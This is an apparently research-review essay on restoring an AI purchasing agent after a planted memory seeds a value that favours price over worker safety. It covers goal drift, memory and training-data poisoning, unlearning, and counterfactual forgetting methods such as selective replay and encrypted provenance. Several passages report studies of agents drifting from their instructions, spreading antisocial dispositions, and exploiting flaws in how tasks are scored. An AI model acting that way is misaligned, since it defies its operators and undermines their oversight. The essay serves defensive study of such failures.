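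Messages from fictional stakeholders pushed the agents towards profit during the second phase, which may have caused some of the failures. The transcript contained the agents' stated reasons as well as their trades. Still, a record of past behavior was enough for some models to miss or disregard a change in their instructions. A purchasing agent that starts a fresh session each week does not carry its transcript forward, so its risk comes from the order history and stored episodes it retrieves.

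Menon and colleagues also had newer models take over from an agent that had already drifted. On their own, the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters despite messages urging them to consider the environment. When they took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 quarters, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder version, where GPT-4o-mini had first spent 32 quarters on a temporary low-emission goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten quarters. The other models mostly identified the goal correctly. They put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

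Whether this counts as drift depends on the measure. Menon and colleagues score the whole portfolio:

$$\mathrm{GD}_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{aligned holdings} - \text{misaligned holdings}}{\text{total budget}}\right)$$

Suppose an agent inherits $80 million in the wrong stocks and invests $20 million of new money entirely in the right ones. Its score is $0.5 - 0.5 \times (20-80)/100 = 0.8$, close to the worst possible score of 1, because the formula also counts the stocks it inherited. The action score used by Arike and colleagues would be 0 if the baseline agent also invested everything correctly.

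Menon and colleagues defend their reading on the grounds that the prompt required the agents to use the total budget, including stocks they already held, and that the same models recovered perfectly in other settings. This is reasonable, since nothing prevented the agents from selling. A purchasing agent tied to a two-year contract lacks that freedom, and one that could reopen the supplier list but never does is an intermediate case. In the takeover experiments, the new model received both the old portfolio and the old transcript. Giving a copy of the new model the same portfolio with a blank transcript would show how much of the failure to sell comes from the situation alone.

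The effect also varied by task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered well from the same kind of takeover. In the trading simulation, all the takeovers under outside pressure continued the same drifted run by GPT-4o-mini, so another transcript could have produced different results.

A model may also respond differently to a history it did not produce. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this as a threat to tests that insert misaligned actions into a model's context and observe whether the model continues them or confesses. If the model can distinguish an inserted history from a real one, its recovery in the test is weak evidence of how it would treat its own mistakes. The purchasing agent placed its orders itself, so the goal reversal test is more relevant to it than the takeovers are.

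The direction of the original shift may matter too. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents readily abandoned instructions that opposed values they held strongly, such as security and privacy, but resisted drifting away from those values. If worker safety is such a value for the model, it may return to that value more easily than it left it. However, the experiments measured drift, not recovery. In the same experiments, comments in a code base could also lead an agent to abandon its instructions, so a comment the agent wrote while it held a seeded memory could conceivably do the same later.

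### Claims that return through shared sources

The purchasing agent's actions are also recorded in sources that other people and systems maintain. A trade newsletter might report that buyers now accept uncertified factories, partly because this agent did, and the agent might read the newsletter in week twelve. Cleaning the agent's own memory store would not remove that report.

In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) studied this loop with factual claims. In each simulated community, two language-model writers produced articles over five rounds about a disputed fact, such as where NASA had held a briefing. Each writer read 12 items per round, including six that repeated the false account and two that gave the correct one. From the third round, two further slots held the writers' own previous articles in one version of the community and outside material of matched length in the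 other.

In the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when earlier articles returned and in 85 of 96 when they did not, a difference of 7.3 percentage points. The number of articles that explicitly endorsed the claim fell from 22 to 14. Writers more often reported it as something others believed, which still gave the next writer every detail needed to repeat it. Six of the seven additional articles came from one model, Kimi-K2.6, so the increase may not be general.

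Liu had also planted an initial false article and withdrawn it at the third round, and by the last round its early copies had expired as well. The claim persisted in both versions because outside sources kept supplying it. A second experiment confirmed the influence of these sources. Liu removed only the false detail from eligible earlier articles and had models write from the edited and unedited versions. Across the 12 facts, the false claim appeared without a rejection in 35 of 48 articles from the unedited histories and 36 of 48 from the edited ones. In the NASA case, the edit removed the name of the wrong city, Houston, and the next writer put it back from the outside material.

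A residual ratio for the purchasing agent could be misleading in the same way. If suppliers' emails keep repeating that certificates are optional, deleting the agent's notes may change very little, even though the notes did carry the seed's influence while they existed. As with derived notes, the experimenter should block the notes and the emails together as well as one at a time. The experimenter also needs to know why the suppliers say certificates are optional. If a supplier says this to every customer, its emails belong to the baseline because the twin would have received them too, but if it is repeating what the seeded agent told it, its emails pass on the seed's influence.

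### Retractions that don't reach other agents

Other AI agents can carry forward a value as well as a claim. A company might have separate agents for purchasing, logistics and payments that all read the same record of past actions. *History Anchors* (2026) describes similar systems, where a planning model, a model that uses tools and a model that checks the work may all read the same growing log. Each model then sees any bad action recorded there.

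*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) found signs that dispositions can spread between models through interaction. Language models became more antisocial after playing conversational games that set individual gain against the common good, and more so when the experimenters had steered the other players to act maliciously. Reinforcing a model's system prompt did not prevent the change and often made it worse. The experiment didn't test whether the change fades after the malicious players leave, but it suggests that restating the purchasing agent's original instructions may not protect it from other agents that picked up its preference.

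A retraction has to follow the same paths as the original message. In simulations of communities that share scientific claims, many members who received a false claim never received its retraction, because of how the community communicated. The simulated members represent people, but a chain of AI agents can also lose a correction. If a retraction is passed on 70% of the time at each step (an invented figure), an agent three steps from the source will receive it only $0.7^3 \approx 34\%$ of the time, even if the original message reached everyone.

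In those simulations, retractions worked best when they came from the original source of the false claim. For the purchasing agent, that suggests sending the correction from the agent's own account to everyone in its message log. The log lists the direct recipients, who can seldom be identified with a rumor, but it doesn't show who forwarded the message outside the company. Surprisingly, delaying a retraction could increase its effect in the simulations. That is a poor reason for a company to wait, because each extra week adds orders, stored episodes and messages that depend on the seeded value.

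The swap test can also check whether other agents preserve the value. The experimenter gives two copies of the purchasing agent a clean memory and the twin's supplier list. One copy works with logistics and payment agents whose memories come from the seeded run, and the other works with the twin's colleagues. Both copies start at baseline. If only the first begins to favour uncertified factories again, the value has survived in the memories of the agents it works with, and it will keep returning until the experimenter cleans those memories too.

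## Reversal after memories have been trained into the weights

Suppose the clothing company fine-tunes its model on the purchasing agent's transcripts at the end of week ten. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of text, adjusting the weights so that this text becomes more probable. The transcripts show the agent choosing the cheapest factory week after week, so the update makes that choice more likely when the model is given similar bids. The experimenter can then delete the seed, the summaries and the supplier policy, but this won't reverse the change to the weights.

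Some memory systems routinely change the model's weights. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (Suri and Manocha, 2026) describes a second network that reads the model's internal activations from each session and compiles them into a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the main model. The system also carries a compressed state from session to session and keeps a separate buffer of exact text. Deleting an entry from the buffer would not change the adapter or the compressed state. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) proposes offline phases that move short-term memories into more stable parts of the model.

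Identical inputs guarantee identical behavior only when both agents run on the same weights. Let $\theta_s$ be the weights after training on the seeded agent's transcripts and $\theta_n$ the weights after training on its twin's. For the same input $x$, it is now possible that

$$p_{\theta_s}(\cdot \mid x) \neq p_{\theta_n}(\cdot \mid x)$$

so an agent with an empty memory store may still be far from baseline.

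The baseline also has to be a copy of the model that went through the same amount of training, because training has effects of its own. In one experiment, *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on false statements about capital cities. Its accuracy on a broad exam fell 4.39 percentage points below that of the original model, but only 0.31 points below that of a copy trained on the true statements, a difference within the noise. Almost all of the loss therefore came from the extra training, but comparing only with the original would have made the false statements seem responsible.

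### Checkpoints, retraining and unlearning

The company could restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of the earlier weights), retrain the model without the affected data, or try approximate unlearning, which is further training meant to remove that data's influence.

| Remedy | Cost | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a checkpoint | Storage, and everything the model has learned since | The exact earlier weights, free of the seed if the checkpoint predates all training on the seeded agent's text |
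| Retraining | Another training run, and the work of finding the affected data | No direct learning from the excluded data, though the remaining data may carry its influence |
| Approximate unlearning | A shorter training run, and often some loss of other abilities | Nothing in general, since tests cover only the questions that someone thought to ask |

If the company trained the model after weeks four and ten, only the checkpoint from before week four is unaffected by the seeded memories. Restoring it also discards whatever the model learned about fabrics and delivery times, which the twin would retain, so the two could differ for reasons unrelated to price or safety. Restoration is easier if the company trained an adapter, because it can remove the adapter and leave the main weights untouched.

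If the agent will keep learning, the company has to restore both its weights and the state of its optimizer, the program that calculates each weight update. *Form and Function* (2026) examines an optimizer that keeps a record of past updates. Correcting the weights after a deletion left traces of the deleted data in that record. Wiping the record helped, but the system was still far from the state it would have reached without the data.

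Retraining depends on knowing which data to leave out. Ding, Huang and Dong (2026), in *When Unlearning Fails*, tested this with robot-control models that learned from their own successful attempts at ten simulated tasks. Five devices shared what they learned. After five rounds, the system was asked to delete some of the training data, and the researchers followed it for eight more rounds. They measured how much of the forgotten behavior came back, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for MiniVLA, a billion-parameter model. MUTE is the researchers' own method.

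| Data to delete | Retrained on the rest | MUTE | Never exposed to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected attempts | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| One device's data | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| One whole task | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Retraining failed because the deleted data had already shaped the model that produced the later attempts, and those attempts stayed in the training set. When the deletion request covered only selected attempts, a system that never saw the data still scored 0.62 (last column), probably because the remaining attempts taught similar skills. Retraining's 0.93 is therefore closer to baseline than it looks, while MUTE's 0.32 is well below baseline. When the request covered a whole task, the forgotten behavior returned completely after retraining, though it would never have appeared in a system that hadn't seen the data.

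MUTE combines unlearning with a record of which model version collected each attempt. It gives each version an influence score $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and scores each attempt at $0.6\,\gamma$, using the $\gamma$ of the version that collected it. MUTE excludes attempts that score 0.15 or more from later training and gives less weight to those between 0.05 and 0.15. An attempt by a version with $\gamma = 0.5$ would score 0.30 and be excluded.

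The purchasing agent needs the same kind of record. After the week-four update, it might write a transcript with no seeded text in its context and still favor the cheapest factory, because the update trained that preference into its weights. To detect this, the record would have to include the model version that wrote each transcript as well as the context.

### Unlearning in an agent that still has a memory

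Approximate unlearning usually pulls the model in two directions. The method known as KL minimization, for example, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is the model's error on the material to be forgotten and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{retain}}$ is how far its predictions on other material have moved from those of the original model. The minus sign rewards the model for getting the forgotten answers wrong. Since the error has no upper limit, this term can go on changing the weights long after the answers have gone, and may damage other knowledge.

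In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model treated this way also has a memory store. They took models trained on facts about 200 invented authors and made them unlearn 5% of those facts. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how much the wording of Qwen3-8B's answers overlapped with the correct answers.

| Qwen3-8B | Facts to forget | Other facts |
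|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| After KL minimization | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| With memory added | 30.1 | 48.8 |
| With memory and a search tool | 36.9 | 63.0 |

In five of the six combinations of model and unlearning method, adding memory raised the score on the facts the model was meant to forget. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restores the agent's access to knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

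The rise from 16.8 to 30.1 is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. According to one description of the set-up, the memory store held no record of the authors to be forgotten. If so, it could not have supplied the missing facts. The score on other facts also rose by 29.7 points, more than twice as much as the score on the forgotten ones. Retrieved notes may only have helped a damaged model phrase its answers properly, which would raise a score based on word overlap. Lin and colleagues also didn't test the original model with memory added, so there is no seeded score for calculating a residual ratio.

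Of the three methods, KL minimization left Qwen3-8B with the lowest score on the forgotten facts when the model answered alone, but the highest when it had memory and search. A company that tested the model only on its own would therefore have chosen the method that performed worst in the complete agent.

Content can also move between the weights and the memory store in either direction, which *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls backflow. A model can regenerate deleted content from its weights and write it back into memory, and content left in memory can enter the next round of training. The paper's method therefore cleans the memory first, then the weights. To clean the weights, it trains the model to answer questions about the deleted content as a randomly initialized network would, so that the model becomes uncertain instead of confidently wrong.

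Random answers are a reasonable target for unlearning a patient's diagnosis but a poor one for unlearning a value. An agent that originally gave worker safety 7 out of 10 hasn't returned to baseline if it now picks factories at random. Unlearning a value would need a different target, such as the twin's choices between the same bids.

### Training on documents marked as false

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that a retraction notice makes a retracted memory harmless when a company keeps it in its training data. The researchers fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of generated documents supporting a false claim. The claims ranged from plausible (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air) to absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

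In one version, every document opened with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another, the warning also identified the false parts. The warnings weakened the models' belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the plausible ones. When asked directly, the models easily recognized from the warnings that the documents were false.

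An instruction to pretend worked better. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that opened with a list of the false facts and an instruction to act as if they were true. When tested without that opening, the model didn't believe the claims. Placing the same instruction above ordinary documents reduced belief but didn't fully prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training on pretence changes how the model plays a role without changing what it otherwise treats as true.

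The researchers also told models after training that they had learned something false and should answer from common sense. The models' belief in the false claims fell only slightly. A similar challenge lowered belief substantially when the same claims came from a system prompt instead. For facts, a retraction seems to work much less well once the information is in the weights than while it is only in the prompt.

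The purchasing agent's few transcripts are a much weaker influence than 40,000 documents written to persuade, so its notice might offer more protection than the warnings did. Leaving the retracted material out of training is still safer, if the company also leaves out the text it influenced.

### When correct answers return but decisions don't

Tian and Rizoiu used a guessing game to trace how false facts learned in training affect decisions. A model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A program then uses the answers to choose one of eight city cards. The program never changes, so any change in its choice must come from the model's answers.

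Eight models trained on false capitals preferred them in 96 to 100% of direct comparisons. But in the game, false training raised the share of choices that landed on the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over matched truthful training. Part of the gap comes from the program, which can correct any single wrong answer. But the direct comparisons still predicted decisions poorly, because models with almost the same scores on them differed widely in the game.

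More training without the false statements did not remove their effect. In one set of runs, 2,048 further updates on other material raised the number of answers naming a false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true capitals restored the facts. In three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, where false statements had originally replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the right capital in 96.4 to 100% of comparisons, but their average accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

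Before the correction, the misinformed models scored between 81 and 94% in the game. Afterwards, they chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so this result does not mean that the falsehood persisted in their decisions. Most of their other choices were wrong too. The correction removed the false answers, but in models that had previously been misinformed, it also damaged the ability to answer the game's questions at all. A residual ratio based only on choices of the false capital would therefore be close to zero even for a model that was far from its baseline.

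The damage may be specific to this training method. When the original training had added false statements alongside the true ones, corrective training lowered accuracy in the game only from 88.8% to 82.7%. In Llama and Gemma models, corrective training also harmed copies that had never learned anything false, so Tian and Rizoiu could not attribute those losses to the misinformation.

A second experiment used real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people but charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, 15 included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 repeated the figure of 183. As with the purchasing agent's notes, a search for the original wording would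 have missed many of the effects.

### Facts kept outside the weights

One way to avoid these problems is to keep removable information out of the weights from the start. Developers train limited memory language models to depend on looking up facts in a database. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested a 382-million-parameter model of this kind by deleting facts and asking about them with the database on and then off.

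The model gave the deleted answer after 0.11% of 12,228 deletions when the database was off. With the database on, the rate ranged from 0.7% in the published database to 13.6% in small databases that Raeesi and Roed had filled with entries pointing to the same answers. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model could still find Washington, D.C., listed as the seat of the country's government.

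Those recovered answers belong to the baseline, as does any inference the agent could have made without the deleted memory. The recovered answers don't belong to it if the deleted entry caused the agent or someone else to write the neighboring entries.

The design is harder to apply to values. The model can look up who won an election, but it can compare two bids without looking up how much worker safety matters, because it already has that weighting from training. The low leakage rate also depends on the facts never having been trained into the model's weights, and fine-tuning on the agent's transcripts would put them there.

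### Values in the training data

The main experiments above concern facts, decisions based on facts, or robot skills. A forum post, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, summarizes work closer to values. In a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues, a base model trained on documents about Claude exploiting flaws in how its tasks were scored began exploiting such flaws more often. The tendency weakened after basic further training but didn't disappear. Two studies from 2026 had different findings on how much such text matters. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems could affect a model's behavior even after later training. Results from Korbak and colleagues suggest that the effect is small compared with the effect of reinforcement learning and doesn't extend far beyond similar situations.

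In the post's own experiment, Qwen3-32B was trained on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain false claim. It then acted as if it believed the claim only when its system prompt identified it as Qwen3. The seeded first-person memory "I have learned that price matters more than worker safety" also describes the agent itself. Training on it might teach the model what this purchasing agent is like, in which case the preference could disappear under a different system prompt and return with the original one.

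None of these studies trained an agent on notes that a seeded value had influenced. Ding and colleagues came closest, with robots that learned from their own earlier behavior. To test values, an experimenter could fine-tune several copies of the model on the seeded agent's transcripts and several on the twin's, empty every memory store, and have each copy choose between unfamiliar suppliers. Differences among the copies trained on the twin's transcripts would show how much variation comes from training alone. Each copy should choose once under the purchasing agent's usual system prompt and once under a neutral one, because testing with the neutral prompt alone could miss a preference that the model has learned to associate with the purchasing role.

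## Restoring the agent to the state it would have had

After week ten, the experimenter could delete the seeded entry, then the supplier policy, then every suspicious summary, and still not know whether to delete more. With the twin run for comparison, the experimenter can stop when the agent's state matches that of the copy that never held the seed, because the agent has then returned to baseline. Several groups have built software that tries to reach this state from a log of what the agent read and wrote. Most of it works on notes and open sessions and does not change the model's weights.

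### The counterfactual criterion

In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues turn the stopping point into a formal requirement: after a request to forget something, the agent must behave as if it had never observed it. They model the running agent as a system whose next state depends only on its current state and on the next thing it reads:

$$R_t = F(R_{t-1},\; o_t;\; \theta)$$

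The state $R_t$ is everything about the agent at step $t$ that software could rebuild, including its conversation, notes, unexecuted plans and KV cache (the intermediate results a model keeps for text it has already processed). The observation $o_t$ may be a user's message, a retrieved memory or the result of a tool call. The fixed weights are $\theta$.

Suppose the seed $z$ first enters at step $\tau$. Remove it from $o_\tau$, leave every other observation as it was, and run the same agent from the same start. This produces a parallel history with states $R_t^{-z}$. A forgetting method $U$ is exact if, at the current step $T$,

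$$U(R_T, z) = R_T^{-z}$$

If an agent samples its words at random, the probabilities of its future behavior must be within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the parallel agent's.

The counterfactual criterion is stricter than a test of whether anyone can still extract the deleted content. Lin and colleagues count an agent's forgetting as successful if no permitted question or tool call recovers more than a set amount of the target information and the agent's other abilities fall by no more than a set amount. A purchasing agent could meet that standard by never revealing the sentence "price matters more than worker safety", yet still order from Factory C every week. It would fail the counterfactual criterion if the parallel agent chose a different factory.

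### Replaying the agent's history

The real agent and the parallel agent start from the same state and read the same things up to step $\tau - 1$. Their states are therefore identical up to that step, and nobody has to recompute that history.

From step $\tau$ onwards, each step takes the whole previous state as input, including whatever the seed changed. The seed may not have influenced a note about fabric at step 90, but proving this would require showing that the model used no seed-affected part of its context when it wrote the note. A log of inputs and outputs isn't enough to show that. Yao and colleagues therefore discard all the original states from step $\tau$ onwards.

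An exact method then has to run $F$ once for every step from $\tau$ to $T$, which is $T - \tau + 1$ steps. If the agent has taken 100 steps and the seed entered at step 80, the replay needs

$$100 - 80 + 1 = 21$$

steps, compared with 100 for starting again. The extra 1 is step 80 itself, which the agent repeats without the seed. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can manage with fewer in the worst case, as long as it can only read the stored history or run the agent forward. None of the parallel states after step 79 exists yet, and each run of $F$ produces one of them.

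Their software, called selective replay, follows the proof closely. While the agent works, the software records which items went into each prompt and what the model wrote in response. When a request to forget arrives, it looks up where the target first appeared, restores a saved state from before that point, and feeds the agent the recorded observations again with the target removed. The agent writes new summaries and plans during the replay. Tools that only read data run again or return their recorded results, while tools with outside effects run in a simulated form, so that no payment goes through twice.

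In tests with sessions that ran 12 turns past the target, starting again required recomputing an average of 1,235 tokens, while selective replay required 133. Part of that saving depends on the test design. Half of the later turns were unrelated to the target, and the software could identify them, so it could have the model reread those turns instead of generating them again. A real log would seldom be enough to identify such turns with certainty. In sessions without unrelated turns, selective replay required as much recomputation as a restart with ordinary caching.

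For the purchasing agent, the bound is close to a full replay. The seed was in its store before week one, and the agent retrieved it with the first set of bids, so $\tau$ is close to 1 and $T - \tau + 1$ is close to $T$. Replay would mean running all ten weeks again on recorded inputs without the seed, which is a twin run. An experimenter who already has a twin can copy its memory store instead, but a company that discovers a planted memory has no twin, and how much it must replay depends on how recently the entry arrived.

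### What replay assumes about the outside world

The proof that replay is exact needs three assumptions. The model must produce the same output from the same input, which in practice means switching off random sampling or reusing the random numbers. The observations after step $\tau$, with the target removed, must be the ones the parallel agent would have received. Most importantly, the agent must not have committed any outside effects since step $\tau$, so that the software can restore its environment from a snapshot.

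The purchasing agent violates the assumption about outside effects with its first order, since restoring a snapshot won't return the shirts or the money. The order also undermines the assumption about observations. In week one, the seeded agent ordered 4,000 shirts from Factory C, and the recorded inbox for week two contains Factory C's confirmation. The replayed agent, which never saw the seed, may have ordered from a certified factory instead. It reads a confirmation for an order it didn't place, and might conclude that Factory C is one of the company's regular suppliers.

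Yao and colleagues acknowledge that replay covers memory entries and reproducible tool results, but not messages that people would have written differently. A responsive simulation would avoid this problem. Replay also doesn't remove related information that reached the agent by another route.

### Other ways of forgetting

Yao and colleagues compared selective replay with simpler methods on 280 scripted episodes converted from three existing benchmarks. In each episode, the agent received the target as a retrieved memory or in a tool result, then used it in an answer and sometimes in a summary or plan. Every method started from an identical copy of the contaminated session. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of episodes in which the target appeared in the agent's answer, tool calls or new memories, so it measures leaked facts, not values.

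| Method | Leaks in one ordinary task | Leaks under any of six probes |
|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 0.86–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete the memory record | 0.86–1.00 | Not reported |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0.00–0.72 | 1.00 |
| Remove the source text, keep what the agent wrote from it | 0.39–0.94 | 0.73–0.97 |
| Remove the source and everything derived from it | 0.00 | Not reported |
| Selective replay | 0.00 | 0.00 |
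| Start again without the target | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Deleting the memory record did not change leakage because the tested session still contained the target, as expected from the identical-input argument. The result is weak evidence of how much a fresh session would retain, which the Forgetting Residue Score measured for derived notes.

Agents instructed to forget the target could still reveal it. The instruction looked more successful in one benchmark, where the leak rate fell to zero, but only because the task never called for the target. Yao and colleagues tested the same sessions in six ways: the ordinary task, a direct question, a request to reason aloud, a question about what the agent had been told to forget, a request to list what it knew, and an unfinished sentence to complete. In every episode, at least one of these got the agent to reveal the target. The question about what the agent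 had been told to forget did so by itself in 87 to 100% of episodes.

They also ran every probe on an agent that had never seen the target, and dropped any probe that gave a false positive. One of the dropped probes was a language model acting as judge, which had a false-positive rate of 34%. A study that relied on this judge would have reported residue in an agent that had none.

Two further tests support the claim that everything after step $\tau$ is suspect. Removing only the source text worked perfectly when the agent had written nothing from it, but the leak rate rose to between 33 and 97% as the agent wrote an answer, a plan and a summary. Cutting only the target's own words out of the KV cache still left leaks in up to 93% of episodes, because the model had processed the surrounding text with those words in its context. The cut also made the agent's tool calls differ more from those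 of an agent that had never seen the target, with a divergence score of 0.47 compared with 0.38 when nothing was removed.

### Acting on a revoked preference

Another part of the audit comes closer to measuring a value. The agent chooses between two nearly equivalent providers after a preference that ruled one of them out has been revoked. An agent can act on the revoked preference without mentioning it, so Yao and colleagues counted how often the agent avoided the provider it had ruled out. They used 30 episodes and presented the providers in both orders, which gave 60 choices per method.

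| Method | Avoided the excluded provider | Residual ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 1.00 | 1 |
| Delete the memory record | 1.00 | 1 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 1.00 | 1 |
| Redact the target's wording and rebuild the session | 1.00 | 1 |
| Remove the source text, keep what the agent wrote from it | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Selective replay | 0.32 | 0 |
| Start again without the target | 0.32 | (baseline) |

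The ratio for removing the source text is

$$\rho = \frac{0.80 - 0.32}{1.00 - 0.32} = \frac{0.48}{0.68} \approx 0.71$$

with a standard error of about 0.08 if the 60 choices were independent. No method left any trace of the revoked reason in the agent's replies, so a test for leaked wording would have passed all of them.

Measuring the baseline matters here. At baseline, the agent avoided the excluded provider only 32% of the time. An agent with no preference might be expected to avoid either provider half the time, so this one must have leaned towards that provider for other reasons. With an assumed baseline of 0.50, the ratio would have been 0.60 instead of 0.71, and a fully restored agent would have had a ratio of −0.36 and seemed to overshoot.

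Telling the agent to forget didn't change any of its choices. This is stronger evidence against relying on such instructions than the leaked facts are, because it concerns what the agent did. But a ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the preference kept its full strength, because a weakened preference can still decide a close choice.

Redaction worked better once the researchers added the excluded brand's name to the list of forbidden words. Avoidance then fell to 0.35, close to baseline, when the software redacted every text in the session, including the agent's own summary. It stayed at 0.80 when the software did not redact the agent's derived texts. Keyword redaction can therefore restore an agent's choices if it covers every note and someone knows which words to look for.

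Unlike most deletion studies, this test includes all three scores needed to calculate a residual ratio, and it scores the agent's choices. It still falls short of a test of seeded values because the preference ruled out one provider, and nobody checked whether it affected choices between providers the agent had never encountered.

### Everything the writer saw

Replay needs a complete log and an environment that can be rewound. Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, instead leaves the agent's history as it is and removes every note that the forgotten item could have shaped. They designed it to protect private information from thieves, but its rule for tracing notes applies equally well to values.

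Under that rule, a note's parents are all the items in the model's context when it wrote the note. The software that assembles the prompt can record them without inspecting the model. Ameur and colleagues also tested a narrower rule, which counts only the three context items closest in meaning to the note.

The narrower rule could easily miss a seeded value. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it, and notes that a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. That week's bids support the purchasing agent's summary, "Ordered from Factory C, lowest unit price". The seed provides no evidence for the summary and may not resemble it much, yet without the seed the agent might have ordered elsewhere.

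Ameur and colleagues prove that if the software records everything in the model's view, a note that does not descend from the seed carries no information about it. They consider the notes in the order the model wrote them. If none of a note's parents descends from the seed, then nothing in the note's context depended on the seed, so the note does not depend on it either.

The proof assumes that the original inputs are independent, which is more plausible for a user's messages than for a buyer's inbox. A supplier's email counts as an original input with no parents, but it may be a reply to an order that the seed caused. To account for this, the company would have to record the order as a parent of the reply, and much of the inbox after week one would then descend from the seed.

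Linera enforces the rule with encryption. Leaving out a fixed label, the key that locks a note $o$ with parents $p_1, \ldots, p_m$ is

$$k_o = \mathrm{HKDF}\bigl(k_{p_1} \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, k_{p_m} \,\|\, F(S, t_o)\bigr)$$

HKDF is a standard function that mixes its inputs into a new key, and $t_o$ is a random tag for the note. The function $F$, which is unrelated to the $F$ in the replay formula, turns the store's master key $S$ and a tag into a secret value. For an original input, the key is just $F(S, t_o)$.

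To forget an input, the system alters $S$ so that $S$ can no longer produce the secret value for that input's tag but still works for every other tag. The input's key is then permanently lost, along with the keys of all notes written from it, directly or through other notes. The agent's software can no longer decrypt these notes, including old copies in backups, so they can't influence the agent and nobody has to find them.

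Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write the notes. They then asked each system to forget the secrets and gave an attacker every file and the current keys.

| Method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each item | 67 |
| Linera, three closest items as parents | 13 |
| Linera, everything in view as parents | 0 |

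In the 13 cases, a surviving note revealed the topic of the secret, such as the existence of a door code. If the removed memory expressed a value instead, revealing its topic could matter as much as revealing its exact wording.

### How far a deletion reaches

Removing everything that saw the forgotten item also removes notes that had no use for it. Suppose users ask to forget a random share $p$ of all conversation turns. A note that draws on $f$ turns survives only if every one of them survives. Each does so with probability $1 - p$, so

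$$P(\text{note survives}) = (1-p)^f$$

If users forget 1% of turns, the probability of losing a note is $1 - 0.99^4 \approx 0.04$ when it draws on 4 turns and $1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 0.78$ when it draws on 150.

$f$ includes indirect sources, so if a summary is written with three earlier summaries in view, all the turns behind those summaries count as its sources too. When Qwen2.5-7B summarized whole sessions in this way, its notes drew on 182 turns on average, and forgetting 1% of turns erased 73.0% of the notes. Putting 182 into the formula gives 84%, which is too high because notes with few sources survive far more often than the average note. Averaging the formula over the actual notes gives 77.2%, much closer to the measurement.

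Ameur and colleagues then had the model write notes from four turns at a time, without retrieving earlier notes. The average number of sources per note fell to 3.8, and forgetting 1% of turns erased only 3.8% of the notes.

However, the law describes randomly scattered deletions, and the experimenter deletes a specific entry, the seeded value. The agent retrieved that entry whenever it compared bids, so almost every later summary derives from it. Something similar happened when Ameur and colleagues added Linera to mem0, which shows its model the last ten messages by default. The model had written 11 memories from six messages, and forgetting two of those messages left only one memory readable.

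The purchasing agent would lose all ten summaries and the supplier policy, along with anything they recorded about fabric faults and late deliveries. It would keep its fabric notes if it had written them in separate calls, with neither the seed nor anything derived from it in the prompt.

### Writing the notes again

The twin would have its fabric notes, so an agent without any is not at baseline. In the audit by Yao and colleagues, removing the source and everything derived from it stopped all leaks, but the agent's tool calls still differed from the clean agent's by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.37 without any removal. Selective replay brought the difference to zero because it also regenerated the missing notes.

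Ameur and colleagues describe a remedy that takes less work, called re-derivation, in which the model writes the lost notes again from the surviving messages and notes. They tested it with 1,323 questions about the conversations, excluding any whose evidence the users had asked the agent to forget. They scored the agent's answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct ones.

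| How the model wrote its notes | Nothing forgotten | 1% of turns forgotten | After re-derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From whole sessions | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| From four turns at a time | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

Going through 169 sessions to rewrite the affected session notes took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. When users forgot 10% of turns, the loss of nearly all the session notes cut the score to 2.0, but re-deriving the notes raised it to 27.3.

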